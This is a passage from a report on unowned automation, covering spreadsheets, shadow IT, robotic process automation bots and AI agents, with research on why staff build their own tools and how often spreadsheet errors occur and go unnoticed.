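# Spreadsheets, shadow IT and software bots as precedents for automation nobody owns

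## What end-user computing, shadow IT, software bots and AI agents are

Unowned automation is software that an organization still runs or relies on although nobody who works there is responsible for it. Much of it starts when an employee who is not a programmer builds a spreadsheet or a short program for a recurring task, and the organization keeps using it after that employee has changed jobs. "Automation" here means that a computer carries out all or part of a task that a person used to do, which is close to the meaning in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025).

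In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an insurance company spends two days each month combining sales figures from four regional offices. She builds a workbook that does this in a few minutes, and her manager asks for a copy. Within a year, the finance team is pasting the total into its monthly report, and someone in another department has linked his own workbook to hers. The workbook now has dependents, meaning people, reports or systems that use its output. In the third year she leaves. She has written nothing down, but she spends an afternoon showing a colleague which button to press, and he presses it every month. In the fifth year the company splits one region in two, and the colleague adds a column where it seems to fit. The total still looks plausible, but nobody at the company can say whether it is right or is responsible for checking it.

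For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset management company. They found that, on average, a spreadsheet there lasted more than five years and was used by 13 analysts. Of the employees, 85% said they often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, and 70% had struggled to understand one they received. Just over half of the tasks they described were calculations that led to a decision, such as choosing the least profitable stocks to remove from a portfolio.

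Robeco is only one firm, though, in an industry that relies heavily on spreadsheets, and figures from other workplaces are lower. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019) looked at two administrative units of a higher education institution. Finance staff said that 29% of their major spreadsheets last beyond two years, and registry staff said 9%. The two units' network drives held more than 39,000 spreadsheet files, most of them probably redundant. In *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), 15.7% of respondents said that they create spreadsheets that often become "permanent assets" of their organization. Spreadsheets that survive can stay in use for many times longer than they took to build. *Spreadsheet Hell* (2008) lists four professional projects, including one that took five months to develop and was still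 live after seven years. So most spreadsheets probably do not last as the analyst's workbook did, and those that do are hard to find among thousands of redundant files.

### The terms

In this report, *end-user computing* means the spreadsheets, small databases, macros and scripts that people outside the IT department build for their own use. A ward manager who keeps the nurses' rota in a spreadsheet with formulas she wrote is doing end-user computing. Researchers use the term loosely, and Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2008), in *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement to reduce risk*, apply it to any application that end users can access, including word processing. According to *Establishing and Measuring Standard Spreadsheet Practices for End-Users* (2008), tools that users build themselves worry organizations because one person builds them outside the normal development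 process, their documentation varies, and they can become quite important to operations without anyone having checked them.

Some end-user applications become business-critical, meaning their failure would cause serious financial, legal, operational or human harm. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a test for identifying them at a mid-sized international bank. An application had to meet only one of six criteria, which included use in financial or regulatory reporting and sending output outside the bank. Chambers and Hamill decided against rating spreadsheets by complexity, because even a simple spreadsheet can cause a large loss at a bank where transactions above a billion euros are common.

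A *script* is a short program, usually a plain text file, that runs a series of commands in order. An office manager might have one that copies the day's invoices from a mailbox to a shared folder every night. A *macro* is a similar sequence stored inside an office document, such as one that sorts and formats a sales report when the user presses a button. Users can write a macro by hand or record themselves performing the steps once, and the program generates the code. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (2011) reports macros in only 1,750 of the 53,645 workbooks at one company, about 3%, with an average of 56 lines of code. In 84 of those workbooks, the code was more than 500 lines long, which is a lot for a finance department to maintain.

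*Shadow IT* is hardware, software or any other solution that employees use inside the organization without formal approval from the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) takes this definition from the researchers Silic and Back, and it applies no matter who built the solution. A sales team that stores customer files in an online service paid for with the manager's credit card is using shadow IT. It is less clear whether the insurance analyst's workbook counts. Chambers and Hamill's bank gave all staff the complete Microsoft Office suite by default, so the software was approved but whatever staff built with it was not. Read literally, Silic and Back's definition makes nearly every spreadsheet shadow IT, and the term is then too broad to separate the risky ones from the rest.

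*Robotic process automation* (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed, rule-based office task by operating other programs, usually through their screens. *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital* (Cascais Brás, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports that American Express Global Business Travel uses it to handle airline ticket cancellations. RPA typically automates what the trade calls a swivel-chair process, in which a clerk reads data in one application, applies a rule and retypes the result in another. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025) describes RPA as working from the outside in. The software imitates the clerk's actions on the screen, so nobody has to change the underlying systems or build a connection between them. Users can assemble the steps as a flowchart without a dedicated IT project, so RPA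 is close to end-user computing even where the company has bought and approved the software.

A *bot* is a single RPA program that performs one task or process. An early example at Britain's Co-operative Bank cancelled direct debits, according to the supplier's announcement in Finextra, *Co-operative Bank automates manual business processes with Blue Prism*. The standards body IEEE adds, in a 2017 definition quoted in *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), that people handle the exceptions.

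An *AI agent* is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out. Canale and Soulis describe a loop in which the program turns the model's output into an action, a tool executes the action, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next output. If an employee tells an agent to chase late payments, it might choose to search the ledger, look up the customers' addresses and send each of them a reminder, whereas a bot would follow steps that a person had fixed in advance.

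Definitions of an agent differ between fields. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four requirements instead of choosing one definition. An agent must work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment rather than only converse, and adapt to more than one narrow function. Canale and Soulis use a broader definition, which a home-made script of a few dozen lines can meet. Their definition is more useful for unowned automation because such a script has no installer, so a search for installed products will miss it. *Shadow AI* is employees' use of generative AI tools or agents without their employer's approval or oversight.

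### From mainframe budgets to agents

The spreadsheet is older than the personal computer. Two Bell Canada engineers, Rene Pardo and Remy Landau, created a spreadsheet program called LANPAR ten years before the better-known VisiCalc, according to Technically We Write's *A look back* (2025). At the time, organizations budgeted with mainframe programs, and a manager who wanted a change might wait months for programmers to make it. Pardo and Landau asked whether managers could make the budget forms themselves.

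VisiCalc brought the idea to the desktop. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of it in the spring of 1978 while watching a professor sketch a business model in which changing one parameter meant recalculating every later entry. He created the program with Bob Frankston, and it went on sale in 1979. Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, says in the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing's future* (2012) that small computers let businesses control their own data without making a huge investment in a mainframe or renting time on one. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and Microsoft Excel in 1985. From 1993 Microsoft also offered Visual Basic for Applications, a programming language inside its office programs that let employees write software within a workbook.

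RPA grew out of macros and "scraping", the practice of reading data off the screens of other programs. Banks were writing scrapers in the early 1980s, according to TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation*. The founders of Blue Prism, the Co-operative Bank's supplier, started exploring the idea in 2001. By the time the bank was planning its 2006 budget, it had automated ten processes in its customer service centre. TechTarget dates the name to 2012, when the analyst Phil Fersht wrote of "robotic automation" and Pat Geary of Blue Prism added the word "process". Cascais Brás and colleagues date it to the early 2000s. TechTarget's version is probably better, since it gives the people and the occasion, though Geary himself is a source for it.

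*A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (2023) dates RPA's entry into the mainstream to around 2015 and cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 53% of companies used it. Cascais Brás and colleagues cite a survey of 250 companies in which the figure was 12%. Deloitte advises clients on RPA, so its respondents may have been keener on it than most companies.

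Agents came soon after. Of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Thirteen of the 30 are workflow products for companies. The customer typically lays out a process as a chain of steps, much as someone building a bot would, and has a language model carry out some of them.

### Unsanctioned, undocumented, unowned and not understood

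People who complain about home-made software tend to confuse four faults. The software may be unsanctioned, meaning that nobody approved it. It may be undocumented, meaning that nothing in writing explains it. It may be unowned, meaning that it lacks an owner, defined here as a named person who is responsible for a piece of automation and has the authority to change it or switch it off. Or it may be poorly understood, meaning that nobody can predict what it will do. Each fault can occur without the other three, as a few invented examples will show.

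Suppose a payroll clerk keeps a private workbook to check the overtime figures from the official system. The IT department doesn't know about it, and her manager would probably tell her to stop. But she has written two pages of notes on it, updates the pay rates every January, and can work out on paper what any cell should show. The workbook is secret, but it has a diligent owner and may be the best-maintained spreadsheet in the building.

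A man at the next desk maintains a macro that IT has approved. He knows every line but has never documented it. This causes no problems while he is there, but when he leaves or goes on holiday, his colleagues have nobody to ask about it. *Breviz* (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2011) reports that only a third of spreadsheets contain documentation and that employees who receive one often spend hours working out its structure. People handing over a spreadsheet tend to think it too simple to need much explanation.

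An approved bot can lose its owner without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a bot enters supplier invoices, a manual lists its steps, and the clerks who used to type the invoices know exactly what it does. If the manager responsible for the bot moves to another division and nobody takes over, the clerks will see what needs changing when a supplier redesigns its invoice, but none of them will have the authority to change it.

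Chambers and Hamill asked their bank's managers for an inventory, a maintained list of automation with each item's owner and purpose. Several highly critical applications were missing from every list because no one felt they owned them. Some applications had become so much a part of daily work that staff no longer saw them as applications, and managers believed others were somebody else's responsibility.

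Lack of understanding is harder to spot, because software that nobody understands can have an approval, a manual and an owner. A pricing model might have all three, but if the manual only explains which cells to fill in, the owner might have to change a cell to tell a colleague how it affects the price. People can also wrongly believe that they understand a workbook. In *Breviz*, Hermans and colleagues describe a professor's workbook for course grades in which the sheet with data from the university's grading system isn't linked to the other sheets, so a user who updates that sheet may believe that all the scores have changed. Such slips are common, and *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025) reports that two of the five spreadsheet errors users report most often involve missing a mistake or misreading the final output of an inherited workbook.

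Chambers and Hamill give a worse case, a workbook that compared trade records in two of the bank's systems. A recorded macro of 400 lines did part of the work, and staff then edited the output heavily by hand. They concluded that the only way to test the process would, in effect, have been to produce a duplicate report independently. An AI agent poses a different difficulty, because its owner can know the instructions by heart and still not know which steps the model will choose. Predictability is a matter of degree in all these cases. The owner of the payment-chasing agent can be fairly sure that it will send reminders, but much less sure which records it will open in the process.

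The faults tend to occur in the same file, but each needs its own remedy. When the insurance analyst left, her employer lost the workbook's owner and, because she had written nothing down, most of what anyone understood about it. The IT department's approval in the fourth year would not have changed the total. A manual would have helped her colleague put his new column in the right place, but it would not have made anyone responsible for checking the result.

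When people had to build every spreadsheet, script and bot, at least one person understood something of each one on the first day, and the pace of human work somewhat limited how many accumulated. Canale and Soulis argue that agents loosen this limit because they leave behind scripts and automations of their own. In their model, shadow IT grows exponentially once these leftovers multiply faster than the organization retires them, which means deliberately switching them off and removing their access to other systems. They present the model as an argument under stated assumptions, not as a measurement. Spreadsheets provide the longest record of how people behave around software they depend on and no longer understand.

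## Why business units build their own systems

The insurance analyst had a good reason to build her workbook, which saved her two days a month. Most home-made systems probably begin with a similar decision. The need is often small, such as a new breakdown of sales that a manager wants by Friday. The official system doesn't produce it, and the IT department could add it but has larger projects to finish first. The employee already has a spreadsheet program and needs nobody's permission to use it. If her first attempt works, she benefits the same week.

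Staff can try out an idea with software they already have, whereas a request to IT usually needs a written case and a budget before anybody knows whether the idea is any good. *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets* (McGeady and McGouran, 2009) describes how tools such as Excel and Access let people with little or no formal training create increasingly complex applications.

Systems that business units build create work later, mostly for other people. Someone has to change the workbook when the sales regions change, and the security team has to protect copies of data it may not know about. Grossman, Mehrotra and Özlük (2007), in *Lessons from Mission-Critical Spreadsheets*, call spreadsheets "accidental legacy systems" when their builders meant them for personal use but the next person in the job inherits them. Economists would call this burden an externality, because the person who decides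 to build the system doesn't bear it.

Business managers also seem to worry less about these risks than IT managers do. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) cites a study based on interviews with ten of each. All ten IT managers described security threats, but only four of the business managers were concerned about security. IT managers may worry more because they get the blame after a breach, or because they know more about security.

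The builder's own department does bear some of the cost. TDWI's *Strategies for Managing Spreadmarts* (2008) describes highly paid analysts who gather and combine data instead of analysing it, and reports that many executives started central data projects just to free them from this work.

### A two-day spreadsheet and a nine-month project

Suppose the analyst needs two days to build her workbook, and IT would need nine months to add the same report to the company's central system. The IT project would take 60 days of programmers' time and 10 days of hers for meetings and testing. Either solution cuts the monthly job from two days to a few minutes. She leaves after two years, and from then on her colleagues spend half a day a month maintaining the workbook. IT would spend eight days in all maintaining its version. The table shows the total days of work over five years, based on these invented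 figures.

| Days of work over five years | Workbook | IT project |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time to build or specify it | 2 | 10 |
| Programmers' time to build it | 0 | 60 |
| Later upkeep by other people | 18 | 8 |
| Manual work saved | 120 | 102 |
| Net saving | 100 | 24 |

The workbook is the easy choice for the analyst. Within a month it has saved her the two days she spent on it, and by the time she leaves it has saved her 46 days. The project would have saved her 20 days, and she would have had to do the task by hand for nine more months first.

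The analyst has no reason to count the 18 days of upkeep, but she would have chosen the workbook even if she had. The workbook also saves the company 76 days of work, as long as the total is right. The company should prefer the project only if it prevents errors, leaks or other trouble worth more than that. A wrong total that led the company to close a profitable office could easily cost more, but most workbooks are never used for decisions like that. So the case against the workbook rests largely on rare and expensive failures, which the analyst is badly placed to judge and would not pay for.

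The workbooks' advantage shrinks when several departments need the same report. If five of them could share one system without extra work for IT, the advantage would fall to about 22 days per department. That assumption favors the shared system, since departments tend to want slightly different things.

### The research on causes

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on shadow IT and on systems that business units run openly, and counted how many papers named each cause. Poor alignment between the IT department and the business came up in 41% of them, and so did shortcomings in the official systems. Employees' motivation and the behaviour of their peers came up in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. These percentages measure how often researchers named each cause, which may differ from how often it operates. Most of the papers were qualitative, and only five used experiments. Interviews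 are a weak source here because people explaining why they went around the official system are likely to blame it.

One detailed case supports them, though. In *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) studied Webfuse, a web system for managing courses that one faculty at Central Queensland University had built for itself. Behrens worked at the university, interviewed 17 people there and checked their accounts against emails and policies. Staff had to upload students' results to the university's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a central package for an organization's main records. They then checked its report line by line for errors, with up to 2,000 results in a large course. With Webfuse, one academic uploaded the results in two clicks and looked only at the errors.

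The IT staff largely agreed with the users. A manager in charge of the ERP system said a reply to a request could take weeks, months or years, and sometimes never came. Another IT manager admitted that Webfuse would probably have been less successful under the IT division, whose priorities didn't include what the academics needed. Both had reason to defend the official arrangements, so their admissions are more convincing than the users' complaints. But Behrens chose a popular system that was easy to get access to, and we can't tell from this case how typical it is.

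Official systems can also fail to fit the work. Mkamanga and Thorne (2021) surveyed 71 employees of a water utility in Malawi for *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting*, and over 70% thought spreadsheets critical to their jobs. The utility had an ERP system, but unreliable infrastructure often forced staff to enter transactions in spreadsheets by hand. Raković, Sakal and colleagues conclude in *Shadow IT*, a literature review, that shadow IT mostly handles non-routine problems that the official system has no function for.

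Poor fit with the official system doesn't explain every case. *The Relation of Shadow Systems and ERP Systems* describes a corporate marketing team that built its own archive for documents in several languages, although the company's ERP system could also archive documents. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Haag and co-authors in which users and non-users of a shadow system found the mandatory system equally useful. If frustration with official software were the main cause, the shadow system's users should have rated the mandatory system lower.

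*Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) offers a way to reconcile these findings. An employee whose official software gets in the way can work on paper, use approved software in an unexpected way, or bring in something unapproved. But employees also adopt unapproved tools when nothing is in their way. For example, someone may join a WhatsApp group for work because the rest of the team expects it. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) cites corporate research in which workplace culture and colleagues influenced the decision to use shadow IT, including colleagues who accepted it but didn't use it themselves.

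Weak enforcement makes it easier for business units to build their own systems. Klotz and colleagues cite one study in which four of nine organizations had no IT policy covering shadow IT, and another in which 80% of the employees who broke IT standards didn't know it. Haag and Eckhardt add that IT managers may knowingly ignore open use of shadow IT because forcing everyone onto the official system wouldn't be worth it. But a missing rule doesn't give anyone a reason to build a workbook, so lax enforcement probably does more to explain how home-made systems spread than why people start them.

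Furstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017), in *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations*, describe how a distant relationship with IT and changing business needs can put a department under time and cost pressure, so it builds its own system. Managers may then come to see the system as a risk and close or centralise it. If they leave the original pressure in place, the department may well build another. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) also lists lagging official tools and slow approval among the causes of unapproved AI use.

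### "Dark matter" and the City of London

Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, compare end-user computing to dark matter, arguing that it is enormous in quantity and importance yet largely invisible to IT departments, researchers and corporate management. They also call it "dark energy", because it supports gains in decision making, science, engineering and daily operations. A company that removed its home-made systems would lose those gains.

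The available numbers are rough. Grossman and colleagues cite a report that some banks were dealing with 15 million spreadsheets, a count that probably includes many copies. They also cite Panko's webcast poll of just over 800 financial professionals and officers, 88% of whom said their firms used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting. People who join a webcast may care more about the subject than most.

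For *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London*, Croll (2007) held anonymous telephone interviews of about half an hour each with 23 people, including bankers, auditors, actuaries and regulators. One described spreadsheets as "Critical – couldn't run the bank without them". Croll estimated that up to 30% of the City's roughly 317,000 financial jobs, or about 95,000, involved spreadsheets in which a serious error could at least damage the user's career. He belongs to a group that campaigns on spreadsheet risk. His interviewees had spent much of their careers working with large spreadsheets, so their accounts show how deeply the heaviest-using firms depended on them.

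Spreadsheets were especially common in newer markets such as credit derivatives, which are contracts that transfer the risk of a borrower defaulting. A contributor to an online forum told Croll that when a customer wanted a trade the official booking system couldn't handle, the firm recorded it in a spreadsheet. It added a few hundredths of a percentage point to the price to cover maintenance and the capital that regulators required against operational risk. The firm therefore did charge for the spreadsheet's later costs when it decided to use one, although the contributor said the amount was subjective.

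Few firms were so careful. The people who built or changed these spreadsheets were almost entirely self-taught, and traders and salespeople tinkered with even the well-engineered ones. Although Croll had not asked about errors, two of the 23 interviewees described recent cases in which a spreadsheet error had led to trouble involving "many tens of millions of pounds".

### Freedom to build or central control

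Defenders of shadow IT can point out that without a home-made tool, people would often have no tool at all. An IT department with a limited budget will sensibly choose the largest projects, so it may never get to a need that matters to four people. Grossman and colleagues' 18 cases include a family dry-cleaning business that tracks productivity in a spreadsheet and a small charity that uses one to allocate costs, and it is hard to imagine a central software project for either.

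People who can program also build systems in spreadsheets. In another of the 18 cases, an experienced software developer built his company's only product, priced at $30,000, as a set of linked spreadsheets because he wanted to change it as fast as he learned from customers. When the spreadsheets grew so large that Excel began to fail, the company started moving the product to a conventional programming language. By then the company had made a couple of dozen sales and knew what its customers wanted.

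Local knowledge is another advantage. The academic who originally built Webfuse knew the work, and when an administrator told one of its developers that she had trouble uploading results, he added a function for it. Users also perform better with applications they built themselves than with other people's, according to a study cited by Klotz and colleagues. The same users tend to rate their own applications more highly, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence than their performance.

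The argument from innovation is harder to assess. Croll quotes the managing director of a regulator who said that complex new financial products could not have happened without the PC. Some of those products, including credit derivatives, later played a part in the 2008 financial crisis, so faster innovation isn't always a benefit. In a later study, *Spreadsheets and Long Term Corporate Survival* (2012), Croll compared companies from the sales database of his former software business with other large UK companies. Those that had bought or asked about spreadsheet software and related training survived significantly longer. But a company that sends off for a catalogue of decision software may be better run to begin with, and the comparison companies no doubt used spreadsheets too.

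The argument for central control is that individually sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. Departments build the same thing several times, their figures disagree, and chief information officers underestimate how much shadow IT there is. Managers at Behrens's university worried most about the "Hit by a Bus" scenario, in which a system loses the one person who understands it. Webfuse was largely safe from this because its team kept documentation up to date and shared knowledge among several people, whose jobs the faculty had formally recognized. The faculty was therefore paying for much of what an IT department provides. Most departments don't pay for this work, which is partly why home-made systems look cheap.

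Central control can also destroy a system, so moving one to IT only helps if IT wants it and has people to look after it. Interviewees believed that the arrival of a senior manager hostile to Webfuse eventually led to the system's transfer to the university's IT division. The division then moved members of the support team to other projects, and many people expected Webfuse to die.

Croll found a third arrangement in the UK's Private Finance Initiative, under which companies built and ran public buildings such as schools and hospitals for an annual fee. The contracts specified what the financial spreadsheet had to do, who was responsible for it and how often to run it, and specialists checked it cell by cell. The deals were large enough to cover the cost of these controls. The insurance analyst's workbook is too small to cover it, yet many small workbooks end up carrying large risks.

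Existing research isn't enough to answer that. *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* describes three companies where managers chose to rebuild the system or move part of the work to IT in 62% of the cases of shadow IT they had detected. That figure counts managers' decisions, which may have been bad ones.

A better test would compare the projects on an IT department's request list that only just won funding with those that only just missed it. Researchers would follow both groups for at least five years, long enough for many of the original builders to leave. They would count the hours everyone spent, the errors independent checkers found, the resulting losses and the needs that went unmet. If the departments that missed out still came out ahead once all this was counted, the case for letting them build would be strong. If a few disasters wiped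 out the savings, companies would have reason to take control of the tools with the most at stake and leave the rest alone. Because a study at one company might not include a single disaster, the researchers would need many companies that could say which tools they had.

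## How errors enter spreadsheets and go unnoticed

Suppose the insurance analyst's four offices, North, South, East and West, sell policies worth 410, 380, 295 and 515 thousand euros in a month, for a total of 1,600. The table shows six ways her workbook could go wrong. The figures are invented, but all six kinds of error occur in real spreadsheets.

| Kind of error | Example | Workbook shows | Correct figure |
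|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped value | A clerk enters East's sales as 259 | 1,564 | 1,600 |
| Wrong formula | The total picks up South's figure for last month, 372 | 1,592 | 1,600 |
| Wrong logic | The analyst averages the offices' commission rates (5%, 5%, 9% and 5%) without weighting them by sales | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Omission | She forgets to subtract 60 in cancelled policies | 1,600 | 1,540 |
| Number typed over a formula | An office reports late, so her colleague types an estimate over the total, and it is still there next month | 1,600 | 1,710 |
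| Range that misses new cells | West splits into West (300) and Coast (215), and the sum covers only the first four columns | 1,385 | 1,600 |

The colleague who added a column in the fifth year may have made the last of these errors. When someone inserts a column between two that a sum already covers, Excel expands the sum to include it. Excel usually doesn't include a column added just outside the summed range, or a new row added at the bottom of a list.

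Typing a number over a formula is hard to notice because the number is usually correct when it is entered, but it no longer updates, so the next user gets a stale one. Panko calls this "hardwiring". *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found it in about 30% of the spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents it, but builders do this in at most half of spreadsheets.

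Researchers often sort errors by cause into mechanical slips, faulty logic and omissions. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes an experiment in which 45% of the errors were in logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object that an auditor who has only the finished file often can't tell the cause. For instance, a formula in JPMorgan's risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which could have been a slip or a misunderstanding.

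Mistyped numbers are rare in experiments, but bad data seems to be common at work. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, and 76% had come across inaccurate data in spreadsheets. Some of it came automatically from databases. Spreadsheet software can also corrupt correct entries, as when Excel converts some gene names into dates.

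### Why a wrong number looks right

A spreadsheet program shows an error code such as #DIV/0! only when a calculation fails. It cannot check whether the result is what the user intended. If a formula points to the wrong cell and that cell holds a number, the program still returns a number. It generally treats a blank cell as zero, and a sum skips any figure stored as text.

The wrong number also tends to be close to the right one, because neighbouring cells usually hold similar quantities. None of the wrong totals in the table is off by more than 14%, and a manager who remembers last month's figure would probably accept most of them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) contrasts this with programming, where errors often cause visible crashes. Programmers learned from those crashes how much testing they needed,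 but spreadsheet users have had few such lessons.

Of the 45 people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed, 43 relied on a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the bottom line seems reasonable. One analyst described a formula that pointed to a blank cell and so dropped a significant part of the analysis. The error was worth several million dollars and passed many sniff tests. The analyst found it by luck on the night of the presentation to the board.

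### The cell error rate

The *cell error rate* is the percentage of cells that contain an original error. If the sales figure for East is wrong and makes the total wrong, only the cell with the sales figure counts. Some researchers divide by all the cells in use and others only by those with formulas, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

Panko's 2016 paper pools 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for set tasks. The average cell error rate was 3.9%. Professional programmers do only somewhat better. In four large collections of industry data, the average error rate ranged from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code, with Cisco at 3.2% and AT&T at 3.7%.

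These are error rates before most testing. Software companies typically devote 30% to 40% of their development effort to testing and inspection, according to Aurigemma and Panko, and ship code with errors in about 0.1% to 0.2% of lines. Few spreadsheets get comparable testing. The larger difference between spreadsheets and commercial software therefore seems to arise after the first version is written.

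Error rates in Panko's list from 2000 vary widely around the 3.9% average, from 1% for groups of three to 21% in a study that counted mistakes before people had a chance to correct them. Most of the participants were students, and it is unclear how much that matters. In one experiment, business students with at least 250 hours of experience in building spreadsheets had half the error rate of undergraduates (1.1% against 2.2%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 people in the experienced group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

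A small rate per cell can still make an error in the workbook very likely. Let *e* be the chance that a cell is wrong, so the chance that it is right is 1 − *e*. If errors in different cells are independent, the chance that all *n* cells are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.039, the chance of at least one error is about 33% for 10 cells, 55% for 20 and 98% for 100. Most people guess far too low. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, says that when 5% of formulas are wrong, many people put the risk for a whole spreadsheet at 15% or 20%, which would be about right for one with four formulas.

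Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a formula copied across 12 months is usually right in all 12 cells or wrong in all 12. *n* should therefore count only the formulas that people wrote separately. The risk can still be high in a large workbook. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 spreadsheets with a median of 1,294 formulas. The median number of distinct formulas, as counted by one of their software tools, was 105, which still gives a risk of 98%.

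Differences between builders matter more. If half of all builders never make an error and the other half get 7.8% of cells wrong, the average is still 3.9%, but only about half of the workbooks with 100 cells contain an error.

The experiments allow a rough check of the formula. In one, 35 students working alone had a cell error rate of 4.6%. Most spreadsheets in this research had 25 to 50 cells. At that size, the formula predicts that 69% to 91% of the students' spreadsheets would contain errors, and 86% did. On an easier task with a cell error rate of 2.2%, it predicts 43% to 67%, but only 35% of the spreadsheets had errors. The formula is roughly right but probably overstates the risk somewhat.

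### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Laboratory spreadsheets are small, and nobody has to rely on them. Auditors have also examined spreadsheets from real organizations. The table lists each audit that covered more than three spreadsheets and for which Panko or Powell and colleagues give a sample size and a result.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
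| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | Serious errors | 21% |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Errors that meant more tax was due | 11% |
| Cragg and King, 1993 | 20 | Errors one auditor found in about two hours | 25% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results off by at least 5% | 91% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | "Major errors" | 91% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | Errors that meant more tax was due | 86% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | Issues that auditors raised on a first version | 100% |

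The share of spreadsheets with errors can be 24% or 94%, depending on which audits one pools. Panko got 24% in 2000 from 367 spreadsheets, most of them from small businesses' tax returns. In 2016 he got 94% from 85 spreadsheets, using only intensive inspections. He reasonably prefers the later audits because their methods were better. But companies usually pay for a professional audit when a model is large and important, so these samples probably contain few simple spreadsheets.

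The critical review by Powell and colleagues mostly examines the evidence behind an earlier version of Panko's average, which put the share of spreadsheets with errors at 94% of 88 and the cell error rate at 5.2%. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about how they defined or found errors. Lawrence and Lee supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the cell error rate. Their figure of 6.9% was the share of distinct formulas that auditors questioned in the first version of each model, and builders then revised the models six times on average. Excluding Lawrence and Lee's spreadsheets leaves 13 and lowers the average cell error rate from 5.2% to about 1.3%, but the share of spreadsheets with errors only falls from 94% to 91%.

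In their own audits, Powell and colleagues also found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets and in 1.79% of 270,722 formula cells. Almost half of the cells with errors had a number written into the formula, which is risky but may give the right answer. Under a narrower definition of error, the cell error rate was 0.8%.

The true rate could be higher. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each file and had no access to the builders, so they sometimes accepted suspicious formulas that they couldn't be sure were wrong. Aurigemma and Panko argue that this pace is too fast, and that auditors who don't know a workbook's purpose will miss errors in its design. They cite audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers that took 25 to 75 hours for a spreadsheet of moderate size.

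### How many errors change the answer

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) worked with the builders of 25 spreadsheets at five organizations for *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. Two researchers checked each file separately, then went through every doubtful cell with the builder. Only 117 of the 381 issues they raised were errors, which is a good reason not to count every issue an auditor raises as an error. The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important result that depended on it.

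Forty-seven of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell and the right one held the same value. Most of the others changed the result by less than 10%, but the largest changed a result by more than $110 million. Of the 25 workbooks, 16 contained an error, 11 contained one that changed a number, and eight contained one that changed a result by more than 10%. Some of the errors above 10% were in parts of the workbook that nobody used any more.

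Powell and colleagues conclude that devastating errors are rare, which seems fair for their sample. But they asked for recent workbooks that the builders understood well. Some builders already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and kept it because it gave the right answer at the time. A successor wouldn't know this, and the formula might later give a wrong answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about workbooks that no longer have an owner.

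Builders also don't seem to take more care when more is at stake. One of the best spreadsheets in the study scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where the worst result of a mistake would have been an inconvenient shift. A major financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were very complex, hard to understand and prone to error.

A spreadsheet error may do no harm if people treat the result as one piece of evidence among several. Of the 44 interviewees whose views Caulkins and colleagues could classify, 25 thought spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions. Ten others used spreadsheets for decisions but weren't particularly worried, mainly because they trusted people to catch serious errors. This protection disappears when no one checks the number before it takes effect. At one health insurer, the units for prescription pills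 changed in a database but not in the spreadsheet, and the mismatch automatically triggered reimbursements that were too high.

### Why reviewers and builders miss errors

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found an average of 60% of the errors. Researchers had usually planted the errors, which might make them easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore gave students spreadsheets with mistakes other students had made. The reviewers found 54 of the 97 mistakes (56%), so planting errors probably doesn't distort the average much. They caught 69% of the slips in entering a formula but only 48% of the errors in planning it.

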